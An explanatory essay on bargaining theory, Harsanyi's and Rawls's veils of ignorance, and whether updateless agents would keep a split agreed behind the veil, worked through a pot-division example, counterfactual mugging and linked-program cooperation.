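# Bargaining behind a veil of ignorance between updateless agents

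## Bargains, veils of ignorance and agents that do not update

Bargaining theory, a part of economics and game theory, studies how parties divide the gains from cooperation. A veil of ignorance, an idea from moral philosophy, is an imagined situation in which parties choose rules without knowing what position, and sometimes what values, they will have. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls each used one to ask what a just society would look like. Neither supposed that real people, who know who they are, had ever made such a bargain.

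A small literature in decision theory describes updateless agents, for whom the imagined bargain might matter more directly. They choose a plan using the probabilities they held before learning anything about their own situation, and they stick to it afterwards. If two such agents would have agreed on a split behind the veil, perhaps both would honour it once the veil is gone, even the one who stands to lose by it.

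### Bargaining problems

A bargaining problem consists of the outcomes the parties could reach by agreeing and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they make no deal. Theorists describe each outcome by its utility to each party, a number that measures how much the party wants it, on a scale where a party choosing between gambles prefers the one with the highest average utility. A two-party problem is then a pair (S, d), where S is the set of utility pairs (x₁, x₂) the parties could reach by agreeing and d is the disagreement point (d₁, d₂). Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that reaching any agreement in S takes everyone's consent, but any one party can bring about d by refusing.

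A party's bargaining strength is how much it can secure without a deal with the other party. Suppose a house is worth 200,000 to its owner and 260,000 to a buyer. Any price in between leaves both of them better off. If another buyer offers the owner 240,000, the first buyer has to beat that, and the range shrinks to between 240,000 and 260,000. The owner is now in a stronger position, even though the house is worth the same to the owner and the first buyer as before.

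An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would improve matters for one party without making another worse off. A sale at any price in the range passes this test, so Pareto-optimality cannot settle the thing the two are haggling over. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that does. Among the outcomes that leave both parties at least as well off as no deal, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises

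(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂),

the product of the two gains over the disagreement point. If money stands in for utility, the house sells for 230,000 and each side gains 30,000. With the rival offer on the table it sells for 250,000, and each gains 10,000 over what it would get without this deal.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack trade goods without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat; and each assigns a utility to every item. Under Nash's rule, which maximises the product of their gains, Bill gives up everything but the box and Jack everything but the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Bill gives up the ball even though he values it more than Jack does (2 against 1). If he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, so their sum would rise from 17 to 18 but their product would fall to 56. Maximising the product and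 maximising the sum can therefore lead to different deals, and Harsanyi's version of the veil leads to the sum. Adding the gains also assumes that a unit of Bill's utility counts the same as a unit of Jack's. The product needs no such assumption, since multiplying all of Bill's utilities by ten doesn't change which trade maximises it.

Nash justified maximizing the product by showing that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal. If the problem is the same from both sides, both parties must get the same utility. Changing the scale on which someone's utility is measured must not change the deal. And if the parties would pick some deal from a set of options, they must still pick it when some of the other options are removed.

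The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that failing to reach a deal is worth 0 to each party and the Nash deal is worth 1 to each. No available outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery giving a small chance of that outcome and otherwise the Nash deal would have a larger product of utilities than the Nash deal. The whole set of outcomes therefore fits inside a bigger, symmetric set whose best point with equal utilities is (1, 1). The first two conditions select that point from the bigger set, and the last condition makes it the solution to the original problem too. The last condition is controversial, and Kıbrıs reports that doubts about it led other theorists to a rival rule, which also depends on the most each party could have hoped for.

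Nash offered the formula as a description of what rational and equally skilled bargainers would do. Others treat it as advice, the kind an arbitrator might give. The distinction matters for any split that is claimed to be fair, because a rule might accurately describe what strong and weak parties would settle on and still strike most people as unfair to the weak.

### What a veil can hide

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls's parties know the general facts of psychology, economics and the other sciences, but not their own personal characteristics, conceptions of the good, or social and historical circumstances. The entry contrasts them with the parties in John Locke's social contract, who know their own wealth, sex, talents and religion. On Rawls's reading, most of Locke's parties could rationally agree to a constitution that reserved political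 rights for men of property, because they would still prefer it to having no government. Rawls's parties cannot use a bargaining advantage as Locke's rich can, because they do not know whether they have one.

A veil of ignorance can hide only a party's *position*. Each party then knows what it wants but not how well placed it will be to get it, so it can compare rules by its own values. Hiding the party's *values* is a bigger step, because a party that might turn out to care about either music or mathematics has to weigh gains for one against gains for the other. This brings back the question of how much each party's unit of utility should count.

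A veil can also cover a party's *existence*, as when two civilisations make a pact and only one of them will survive. The analysis then has to assign a value to never existing, and that value may largely determine the result. Lastly, a veil can cover *facts that a party could work out by thinking*. The millionth digit of pi is fixed, but two people who have not calculated it can treat it as a gamble and make a deal that depends on it. This veil is flimsy, because either party can lift it by doing the calculation.

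### Before, between and after

In a group of a hundred people, ten will fall ill, but nobody knows which ten. Treating one person costs 10,000, more than any of them can pay alone, and going untreated is as bad as losing 50,000. If each person puts 1,000 into a common pool, the pool will cover treatment for all ten.

Before anyone is diagnosed, each person has a one in ten chance of losing 50,000, an average loss of 5,000, and the pool removes that risk for 1,000. At this *ex ante* stage, the pool is a good deal for every member. Each person then takes a private test and enters the *interim* stage, knowing their own situation and nobody else's. Ninety of them learn that they would get nothing for their 1,000. If they pull out, the remaining ten would have to pay 10,000 each, which they cannot afford, and the pool collapses. If the pool goes ahead, then *ex post*, when everything is known,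 it has left ninety people 1,000 worse off than they would have been without it and ten people 49,000 better off.

In economics, a participation constraint requires that a party do at least as well inside a deal as outside it, given what it knows. The pool meets this constraint for everyone ex ante but fails it for ninety people at the interim stage, and only the members' knowledge changes in between. Moving from the interim to the ex post stage doesn't affect anyone's choice in this example, but it does in many bargains, where a party knows its own strength and has to guess the other side's.

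Ordinary insurance avoids the problem with a contract signed before the test and enforced by a court. Without a court, the outcome depends on how the members decide once they have their results.

### Policies and updateless choice

A policy is a complete plan that says what to do for every observation the agent might make. "Pay if the test is clear, pay if it is not" is a policy, and so is "pay only if ill". An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking in the evidence in question. An updateful agent first revises its probabilities on what it learns and then picks the best act. Having seen x, it chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

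Σ P(w | x) · U(w, a),

where *w* runs over the ways the world might be, P(w | x) is the probability of *w* after seeing x, and U is the agent's utility. An updateless agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(w) · U(w, π),

using the prior P(w) throughout, and when it then sees x it does whatever π prescribes for x.

The computer engineer Wei Dai first set this out in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Dai asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm and to consider what would follow from returning one output rather than another on a given input. The algorithm ranks its outputs by how well they make things go across all the worlds it cares about, always including those its input seems to rule out. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT) came later.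 Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Vladimir Nesov as co-inventor. A few months before Dai's post, Nesov had described counterfactual mugging, the puzzle where the theory's recommendation seems strangest.

Dai's first version chose the best output for each input separately, so it could fail to coordinate with itself. The LessWrong wiki gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that expects it would have taken the $10 in the other case does best to take the $10 in this one, and can get stuck there. Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, chooses a single policy covering all inputs, so it takes the $20 either way. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) summarizes this version as an agent that does all its calculating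 before any input arrives and then only looks up what the best policy prescribes.

No real agent could do this by brute force, because the number of policies grows too fast. In *UDT1.01*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor calculates that an agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations and picks one of two acts after each already has around 2^1,000 policies. Updateless agents are idealisations, like Nash's perfectly informed bargainers.

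In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an updateless agent learns as much as any other agent and reacts to the news as its past self would have wanted. He was objecting to the picture of an agent that refuses to learn things. Dai's post gives an example in which an agent has to predict the colour of each ball as it comes out of an urn holding five red and five white balls. The best policy is to give red a probability equal to its share of the balls still in the urn, and an ordinary updater would give the same probabilities.

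The two kinds of agent act differently only when what happens in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another. In the insurance pool, suppose that payments are due after the test and no court will enforce them. If the organisers can predict how each applicant will behave and admit only those who would pay whatever the result, "always pay" costs 1,000 on average. "Pay only if ill" gets the applicant turned away, at an average cost of 5,000. An updateless agent therefore pays even after a clear test. If the organisers cannot predict behaviour, "pay only if ill" costs 100 on average, as long as the others keep the pool going, and an updateless agent lets them pay. So updateless choice gives an agent a reason to share only if its prior links its conduct in one situation to its outcomes in another.

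Keeping to a policy can also mean carrying out a threat. In another of LessWrong's examples, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. He steals something small, and by then beating him up would take effort and gain her nothing. An updateful Alice lets it go, but an updateless Alice may carry out the threat if being the sort of person who does so makes theft unlikely enough under her prior.

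### Acausal trade and the proposal

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who, unlike the pool's organisers and applicants, cannot interact at all. Each acts on its reasoning about what the other would do. In the example in LessWrong's *Acausal Trade*, one agent mainly needs time and another mainly needs space, and either may find itself in a universe rich in what the other wants. Each does better on average if both are the kind of agent that uses such a universe for the other's benefit. According to the same page, the weaker side must be able to do something that makes the trade worthwhile for the stronger side.

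The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that hypothetical agreements bind nobody. The reply on Rawls's behalf was that the agreement behind his veil doesn't need to bind anyone, because it only helps people see what they are already committed to. The claim about updateless agents is stronger, because it concerns what they would actually do. An updateful party that learns it is strong has reason to reopen the deal, as the healthy members of the pool did. An updateless party keeps choosing by the probabilities it had before it learned its position, and in that sense it stays behind the veil. Two such parties might therefore keep the split they would have agreed to there, without a contract or anyone to enforce it.

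## Dividing a pot before anyone knows who is strong

The simplest test of that idea has two parties dividing a pot of 100 units. If they make no deal, the strong party gets 60 units and the weak party gets nothing. Each party's utility is the square root of its share, so 25 units are worth 5, 100 units are worth 10, and each extra unit adds less than the last. Behind the veil, each party has an even chance of being the strong one.

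A deal that gives *x* units to the strong party is then worth the same to both of them:

½√x + ½√(100 − x).

This is highest at x = 50, where a party gets √50, or about 7.07, whichever position it lands in. With no deal, the average is 3.87.

Suppose instead that the parties learn their positions first and then bargain. The disagreement point is now √60, or 7.75, for the strong party and 0 for the weak one, and the Nash bargaining solution maximises

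(√x − √60) × √(100 − x).

The maximum is at about x = 86, where the strong party gets a utility of 9.27 and the weak party 3.76. Someone who doesn't know which party they will be gets an expected utility of 6.51 from this deal, the same as from 42 units for certain. The even split gives them 50 units for certain, so they would give up as many as 7 units to get it instead.

The results differ because the parties bargain at different times. If they applied Nash's formula behind the veil, they would also get 50/50, since any split by position is worth the same to both and they have nothing to haggle over. But the even split leaves the strong party with 10 units less than it could secure alone, so it has a reason to back out once it knows its position.

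### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1953) first gave the general argument behind the 50/50 split in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*. He wanted to separate moral judgements from personal preferences. In a later example of his, a wealthy capitalist prefers capitalism because socialism would make them a minor official at best. That is a personal preference. The capitalist would be making a moral judgement if they chose between the two systems as though they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position in society.

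As Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), the argument imagines an impartial observer with a 1/n chance of being each of the n members of society, complete with that person's tastes and circumstances. It assumes that the observer chooses between gambles rationally, which in this theory means maximising expected utility. It also assumes that, when the observer imagines being one particular person for certain, they rank gambles as that person would. The value of a social arrangement to the observer is then

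(1/n) × (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ),

where U₁ is the first person's utility under the arrangement, and so on. The observer picks the arrangement with the highest average utility. If the chances are unequal, each utility gets its own probability as a weight, and the total is the Harsanyi sum.

A second argument, from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, needs no veil. It assumes that society's ranking of gambles is as consistent as each person's, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why this leads to a sum. Imagine a coin toss that gives Ann and Bob each a treat on heads and neither of them anything on tails. A different toss gives a treat to Ann alone on heads and to Bob alone on tails. Each of them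 has a 50% chance of a treat either way, so neither cares which toss takes place, and society must not care either. If an outcome without treats has a value of 0, it follows that

value(both) = value(Ann alone) + value(Bob alone).

Someone who prefers the first toss because it never leaves Ann and Bob unequal will reject the argument at this point. For anyone who accepts it, society's ranking comes from a weighted sum of utilities, but the argument doesn't determine the weights.

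### Why the parties split the pot evenly

In both arguments, the 50/50 split depends on the square root, not on a premise about equality. Square-root utility has diminishing returns: each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, so a party behind the veil wants to move units from the position that has more to the position that has less. If utility were simply the number of units, every division would have an average utility of 50, and the party would be indifferent between 50/50, 80/20 and 100/0. If utility were the square of the share, the party would prefer to give the whole pot to one position, because the average would be 5,000 rather than the 2,500 from an even split.

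Diminishing returns help the weak party behind the veil, but hurt it when the parties bargain already knowing their positions. With utility equal to units, the Nash solution maximises (x − 60) × (100 − x), which gives an 80/20 split. With square-root utility, the weak party gets only about 14. At 80/20, one more unit raises the weak party's utility gain by 2.5%, because its first few units were already worth a lot to it, and raises the strong party's by 4.7%. The product of the two gains therefore grows if the strong party takes more.

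Rawls objected to giving such curves any role in justice, because economists infer them from how people gamble and he thought attitudes to gambling had no moral significance. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, replied that people's gambling choices merely reveal how much they care about what they could win or lose. Someone who pays $5 for a one in a thousand chance of $1,000 must care at least a thousand times as much about the $1,000 as about the $5.

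The economist Amartya Sen raised a related doubt about whether Harsanyi had given an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the doubt with two people who could have five units of well-being each, or ten for one and none for the other. Total well-being is the same either way, but if utility is the square root of well-being, the sum of utilities is higher when each has five. Harsanyi's argument leads to adding up utilities, so a separate argument has to show that utility increases linearly with well-being. Without that argument, his result only links how a person feels about risks to their own well-being to how they should feel about inequality between people.

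### Rawls's rule and Harsanyi's reply

Rawls thought that parties behind a veil should follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. His parties therefore judge a society by how it treats its worst-off members. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, connects this to Rawls's claim that his veil leaves the parties with "no basis for probability calculations". Rawls accepted that equal probabilities would be reasonable if the parties had to use probabilities, but he objected to their using any that did not rest on evidence.

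In the pot example, the maximin rule leads to a 50/50 split whether or not utility is linear, as long as both parties measure it in the same way. It diverges from Harsanyi's rule if the parties can split the whole pot 70/30 but an even split uses up 20 units, leaving 40 for each. The average utility is then 6.92 for the 70/30 split and 6.32 for the even one, so Harsanyi's rule selects the 70/30 split. Maximin selects the even split because the worse-off party gets 40 instead of 30.

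Harsanyi's main objection to maximin was that nobody could live by it. Suppose someone in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago, which they would have to fly to. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires them to stay in New York, no matter how safe the flight is or how much better the Chicago job is. It would also forbid them from ever crossing a street, because a car might kill them.

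He also denied that the parties could avoid using probabilities. Someone might be offered a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. Taking the first bet means acting as if the candidate's chance of winning is at least one half, and taking the second means acting as if it is at most one half. Similarly, a party that follows maximin acts as if it is nearly certain to end up in the worst position, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that belief.

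Harsanyi's moral objection to maximin concerned a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Under maximin, the cancer patient gets it. Rawls answered in 1974 that he meant the rule for the basic structure of society, not for decisions in a clinic. In a postscript, Harsanyi pointed out that a whole country faces the same choice when it decides which of hundreds of thousands of patients should have priority.

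These examples make a strong case against maximin as a general rule for acting under uncertainty. They matter less to another of Rawls's arguments, which Chung also describes. Rawls thought utilitarians treat society as if it were one person, who can sensibly accept a loss today for a bigger gain tomorrow. When the loss falls on one person and the gain goes to another, nobody receives both. Harsanyi's assumption that you have an equal chance of being anyone doesn't change that for the people who live with the result.

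Rawls's reason for refusing to use odds does not apply to updateless agents, though, because they choose by a prior and so always have odds to use. But an agent's prior may not give each position an equal chance, and the other party's prior may differ.

Some philosophers have looked for a rule between the two. Chung reports that Lara Buchak accepts the equal odds but lets the parties give extra weight to the worse outcomes. In the example where an even split uses up 20 units, the parties would choose 40 each if they weighted the worse position at more than about 0.71 instead of 0.5. Orri Stefánsson reaches a similar position by supposing that the parties prefer known odds to unknown ones. He concludes that the argument from the veil is too sensitive to such assumptions to settle what a fair distribution is.

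### Comparing one party's utility with another's

Because the veil has so far hidden only the parties' positions, each party could weigh them by its own square-root utility. If the veil also hid their values, the parties would have to compare one party's utility with the other's.

The utility numbers alone are not enough to make that comparison. A party's utility function describes its choices between gambles, and doubling every number in it leaves those choices the same. If the weak party's utility is written as twice the square root of its share, its wants and behaviour do not change, but the Harsanyi sum becomes √x + 2√(100 − x). This is highest at x = 20, so the weak party gets 80 units. Nash's rule ignores such changes of scale, so its split stays at 86/14.

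A maximin rule applied to utilities goes wrong in the other direction. The weak party now looks twice as well off at any share, so equalising utilities means giving it only 20 units. Rawls avoided this by comparing primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. Maximin still leads to 50/50 if it compares units instead of utilities.

| Rule | Square-root utility | Utility equal to units | Square root, with the weak party's numbers doubled |
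|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility (Harsanyi) | 50/50 | any split | 20/80 |
| Best worst-case utility | 50/50 | 50/50 | 80/20 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 86/14 | 80/20 | 86/14 |

*Each cell gives the strong party's share first.*

Harsanyi argued that people can compare utilities because the same psychological laws govern everyone, so anyone with another person's biology and life history would have that person's preferences too. To compare their own utility with someone else's, people must imagine how well off they would be with that person's body, past and circumstances. He added that people make these comparisons all the time, such as when deciding which friend would enjoy a present more, and that they often agree on the answer. His defence is persuasive for humans but has less force for parties that might not share a psychology, such as two civilisations that evolved separately.

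Even for human beings, the argument from the veil lacks the information needed to compare how well off people are. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2004), in *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice*, imagine an observer deciding whether to be Alan with $1,000 or Barbara with $3,000. Harsanyi's observer knows everyone's attitudes to gambling and the total amount of money, but still cannot tell whether Alan with $1,000 is better off than Barbara with $3,000.

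### When the veil favours the better off

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer fill the gap by assuming that there are facts about who is better off than whom, and that the observer would always rather be the better-off person. They prove that these assumptions determine the observer's preferences completely if everyone has the same attitude to risks to their own welfare. If people's attitudes differ, no preferences can meet all the requirements.

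The economist John Roemer had already concluded in *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance* (2002) that Harsanyi's observer would transfer resources from disabled people to able ones. For example, suppose two people share 100 units of a resource. One gets a unit of welfare from each, while the other has a disability and needs two for the same welfare. Each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. The sum of utilities is highest when the able person gets 67 units and the disabled person 33. Starting from equal shares, the observer would take 17 units from the disabled person, who was already worse off, because the able person gets more utility from them. Equal welfare would require 33 units for the able person and 67 for the disabled one.

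The direction of the transfer depends on how cautious the two people are. If utility were the logarithm of welfare, which flattens out faster than the square root, the observer would give them 50 units each. With a still more cautious utility function, the disabled person would get more than half. Many people expect a veil to protect whoever is worst off. The result shows that choosing as if one could be anyone does not guarantee this, though not every veil of this kind harms disabled people.

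Moreno-Ternero and Roemer also corrected the general theorem in Roemer's earlier paper, which had tacitly assumed that everyone has the same attitude to risk. The examples in that paper satisfy this condition and still hold. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer accept that the veil is impartial, but conclude that justice also requires a further principle, and they propose solidarity.

### A scale on which the rules agree

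The three rules need different information. Harsanyi's needs the chance of being each person and the scale on which to measure each person's utility. Maximin, when applied to utilities, needs a common scale and a zero point for each person, but no probabilities. Nash's rule needs a zero point, which the disagreement point provides, and it can account for probabilities by giving the parties unequal weights. Because it needs no common scale, it is attractive to parties who can agree on what would happen without a deal but cannot compare their utilities.

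Whenever some deal would benefit everyone, the parties' utilities can be rescaled so that Harsanyi's rule and maximin both select the Nash solution. Nash's own proof uses this rescaling, which makes the Nash deal worth 1 to each party and leaves no available outcome with utilities that add up to more than 2. The Nash deal therefore has the highest average utility. Any outcome worth more than 1 to one party must be worth less than 1 to the other, so the Nash deal also has the best worst case.

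In the pot example, the strong party gains 1.52 in utility from the Nash deal and the weak party gains 3.76. Rescaling both gains to 1 makes the strong party's utility count about 2.5 times as much as the weak party's. With those weights, the Harsanyi sum and the smaller of the two rescaled gains are both highest at 86/14.

The agreement is elegant but gives the 86/14 split little independent support. The weight of 2.5 comes from the Nash solution, which already reflects the strong party's outside option. Someone who believed on other grounds that the two utilities should count equally would have no reason to accept that weight.

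With three or more people, many deals may satisfy both rules after the rescaling. If one person's rescaled utility is very small, that person is the worst off under every deal, so maximin doesn't determine how the others share what is left. Requiring everyone to have equal rescaled utility leaves only the Nash solution.

A deeper doubt is whether the veil is neutral at all. People do not have ready-made utility functions, so whoever sets up the problem has to choose how to represent what each person wants, and that choice can change the outcome. The method also counts preferences rather than welfare. If nearly all the parties were machines that wanted paperclips and felt nothing, someone behind the veil, who might turn out to be any of the parties, would give the machines' preferences great weight. Many utilitarians would give those preferences no weight, except perhaps because of the machines'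 bargaining power.

### Predicting choices behind the veil

Kariv and Zame (2008), in *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a person's choices behind the veil follow from how they choose between gambles with their own money and how they choose between ways of dividing money among themselves and others when they know which share is theirs. They argue that choices behind the veil therefore cannot be separated from ordinary tastes. Harsanyi and Rawls both thought that, unlike ordinary tastes, these choices had to meet a standard of reason.

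The proof replaces each division with the sum a person would find equally good if they received it and everyone else got nothing. Suppose someone values a unit for the other party half as much as a unit for themselves. Getting 80 while the other gets 20 is as good to them as having 90 alone, and getting 20 while the other gets 80 is as good as having 60 alone. Behind the veil, an 80/20 split is therefore equivalent to an even gamble between 90 and 60, and a 50/50 split is equivalent to 75 for certain. Their ordinary attitude to risk determines which they prefer. For a completely selfish person, a choice behind the veil is a choice between gambles on their own share.

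The reasoning assumes that if each possible result of one gamble is at least as good as the matching result of another, then the first gamble is at least as good overall. It also assumes that nobody considers any division worse than everyone getting nothing, and that for any division, some amount of money for oneself alone would be at least as good.

Kariv and Zame show with examples that these last two assumptions are necessary. Suppose two people care only about how far ahead of the other party they are. They make the same choices with their own money and between known divisions, but the second feels each unit behind twice as strongly as each unit ahead. Behind the veil, an 80/20 split gives each of them an even chance of being 60 ahead or 60 behind. The first is indifferent between that and an even split, while the second strongly prefers the even split. Their ordinary choices would not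 have revealed this difference. A similar problem arises for someone so altruistic that no private fortune could compensate them for others going without.

The assumptions seem reasonable for most people, but they are awkward for the idea that a veil reveals one fair split. In the earlier pot, where an even split uses up 20 units, a selfish party with square-root utility prefers 70/30, while a selfish and far more cautious party with utility −1/(share)² prefers 40 each. Both are behind the same veil with the same even odds, and neither has made a mistake. If two updateless agents differ in this way, we can know that each would keep to the bargain it would have made beforehand without knowing which bargain that is.

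## One agent that could have landed on either side of a coin

That difficulty goes away if the two parties are possible versions of one agent, since they then have the same values and attitude to risk. Instead of bargaining, the agent only has to decide whether to keep to the policy it would have chosen before learning which version it is.

### Paying after the coin has landed

A predictor that never lies and always foresees the agent's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 1,000, provided the agent would have paid on heads. The agent learns this only after the coin has landed heads, so paying the 100 will bring it nothing.

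Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

½ × (−100) + ½ × 1,000 = 450,

and a policy of refusing was worth 0. An updateless agent still goes by those numbers after seeing heads, so it pays. An updateful agent now gives heads a probability of 1, compares losing 100 with losing nothing, and refuses. This is counterfactual mugging, with smaller stakes than in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), where the prize was 10,000 and paying was worth 4,950 in advance.

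Nesov ruled out two simple reasons for paying. The agent will never meet the predictor again, so it gains nothing from a reputation for paying. Paying can't benefit versions of the agent in parallel worlds either, because the coin lands the same way in practically all of them. According to LessWrong, people generally agree that an agent able to commit to paying in advance should do so, but they disagree about whether an agent that never had the chance should pay.

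*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) defends the updateless side by arguing that an agent that chooses whole policies never does worse than one that updates first. The policy chooser can always imitate the other agent, but the reverse is not always possible. The conclusion is correct if "worse" means worse on average under the prior, but the agent refusing to pay has seen the coin and no longer cares about that average. The argument will mostly persuade people who already think agents should be judged by it.

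Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called cousin_it independently proposed a variant that is harder for the updateful agent to dismiss. The predictor asks for 100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays 1,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An updateless agent comes out 900 ahead either way, while an updateful agent gets nothing. So an agent can be certain to do worse if it ignores what it would have done on the other side. But *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes cases like this, where the agent that pays also gains, from Nesov's original, where the gains go to "other possible selves" that the agent no longer believes in. Dividing a pot is like the original, because a strong agent that shares ends up with less than it could have kept.

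### Insurance between two versions of one agent

The heads version pays a premium of 100 and the tails version collects 1,000, so the deal resembles the insurance pool, with one agent as both the healthy member and the sick one. The terms are far more generous than an insurer's, since an insurer that broke even on a fair coin would pay out only 100. The money also goes to a version with no special need for it, whereas ordinary insurance helps whoever is worse off.

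An updateless agent therefore does not always pay. Suppose its entire wealth is 100. With square-root utility, refusing gives a utility of 10 and paying gives an expected utility of about 16.6, so it pays. With the far more cautious utility −1/(wealth)², being left with nothing is infinitely bad, so it refuses even from behind the veil.

Whether an agent pays also depends on its prior. An agent whose prior gave heads more than 10 chances in 11 would refuse, because the premium would cost more on average than the payout brought in. In the discussion of Nesov's post, one commenter invented "No-mega", who pays a prize to anyone who would have turned the original predictor down. Another calculated that, with a prize ten times the premium, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below 9/29, or about 31%. Defenders of paying answered that the puzzle specifies which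 predictor has turned up. But an updateless agent decides by how likely each predictor was under its prior.

A commenter also offered an everyday version. Two tickets are left in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. You are away, so your neighbour Bob spends $100 to buy you one. It loses, and he would like his money back. Two people replied that you owe it to him. Others pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and that it is unclear whether he would have handed over a winning ticket only to someone who would have repaid him for a losing one. If he would have handed it over anyway, repaying him may be decent, but being willing to repay him would not have helped you get the prize.

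Scott Garrabrant's card game shows that the puzzle is not a trick. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance and may show it to Bob, who predicts her behaviour almost perfectly. He then states his honest probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she always loses 25 cents. By hiding a low card, Alice gives up 25 cents so that she would have lost 75 cents less if she had drawn a high one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, and adds that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise.

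### Replacing the predictor with another agent

Nesov's predictor supplies the money and also makes the agent's outcome on tails depend on what it would do on heads. For two agents to share a pot without a predictor, something else has to create that dependence.

In the pot example, let a fair coin decide which of two agents, A and B, is strong. The pot reaches 100 only if the weak agent helps, and the strong agent then holds all of it and decides how much to hand over. They have no contract and will not meet again. Suppose for now that the weak agent always helps, that A would hand over *a* units if strong, and that B would hand over *b*. A's expected utility before the toss is

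½√(100 − a) + ½√b.

If both agents run the same program, *a* and *b* must be equal, because the program gives the same output whenever its input is "you are strong". The formula is then the same as behind the veil, so the best policy is again to hand over 50, which is worth 7.07 to each agent.

If B's policy does not depend on A's, then *b* is a fixed number and A's choice affects only the first half of the formula, which is highest when A hands over nothing. If B would hand over 50, A gets 8.54 on average by keeping everything when strong and 7.07 by sharing. B can reason the same way, and if both keep everything, each averages 5. A weak agent that expects this has no reason to help, and without its help the average falls to 3.87, as with no deal. A is updateless throughout this calculation, but it still keeps the pot because sharing when strong would not increase what it receives when weak.

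A link between the programs is not enough either. Suppose A and B run the same program but update on what they see. Once A knows it is strong, it also knows that B is weak and will never hold this pot, so what B would have done with the pot no longer matters to A.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these two ingredients formally. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. You can see that your opponent runs the same source code as you. If choosing a policy changes only your own compiled copy of the code, you should defect. If it changes how the code compiles everywhere, your opponent changes with you and you should cooperate. An agent could decline to update and still think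 of its choice as changing only its own copy. In the pot example, that agent would keep everything, even when facing its own twin.

The link can also be partial. Suppose there is a probability *p* that B's policy matches A's, and that otherwise B's policy has nothing to do with A's. The best amount for A to hand over when strong is then

100p² / (1 + p²).

This is 50 if the match is certain, 45 if *p* is 0.9 and 20 if *p* is 0.5, so the amount the strong agent gives falls quickly as the other agent becomes less like it.

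Running the same program is one way to create a link. *Conditional Recall* describes another, program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Agents commit to their source code and read each other's before they act, so A's program could hand over 50 only if the other agent's program would do the same. This works less well if the agents cannot read all the code or could change it afterward. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) applies a similar idea to Rawls's veil. In his version, the parties choose principles of justice between generations based on what their choice would be evidence for, rather than what it would cause.

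Two agents in the pot example will therefore split the pot evenly, without a contract, if each agent's prior covers both being strong and being weak, each cares how it fares in both positions, and their policies are linked. With square-root utility and an even chance of being strong, the best amount to hand over is then 50.

The condition on the prior fails for an agent that has known from the start that it is strong. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) explains why such an agent is hard to persuade. An updateful agent that expects deals like Nesov's has a good reason to commit to honouring them, but this reason to pay disappears if the predictor turns up before the agent has committed. The agent could still have a reason to pay if it cared about what happens in worlds that it knows are not its own, so what an agent cares about can sometimes make up for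 a prior that came too late.

### Where selfishness comes from

An agent that could have landed on either side of a coin may not care how it fares in both positions, even though "it" sounds like the same agent either way. In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Wei Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent.

The simplest agent values only its own perceptions. Another has a fixed utility function over the whole world that contains a detailed description of the agent from the start, so it favours whoever fits that description. The third starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

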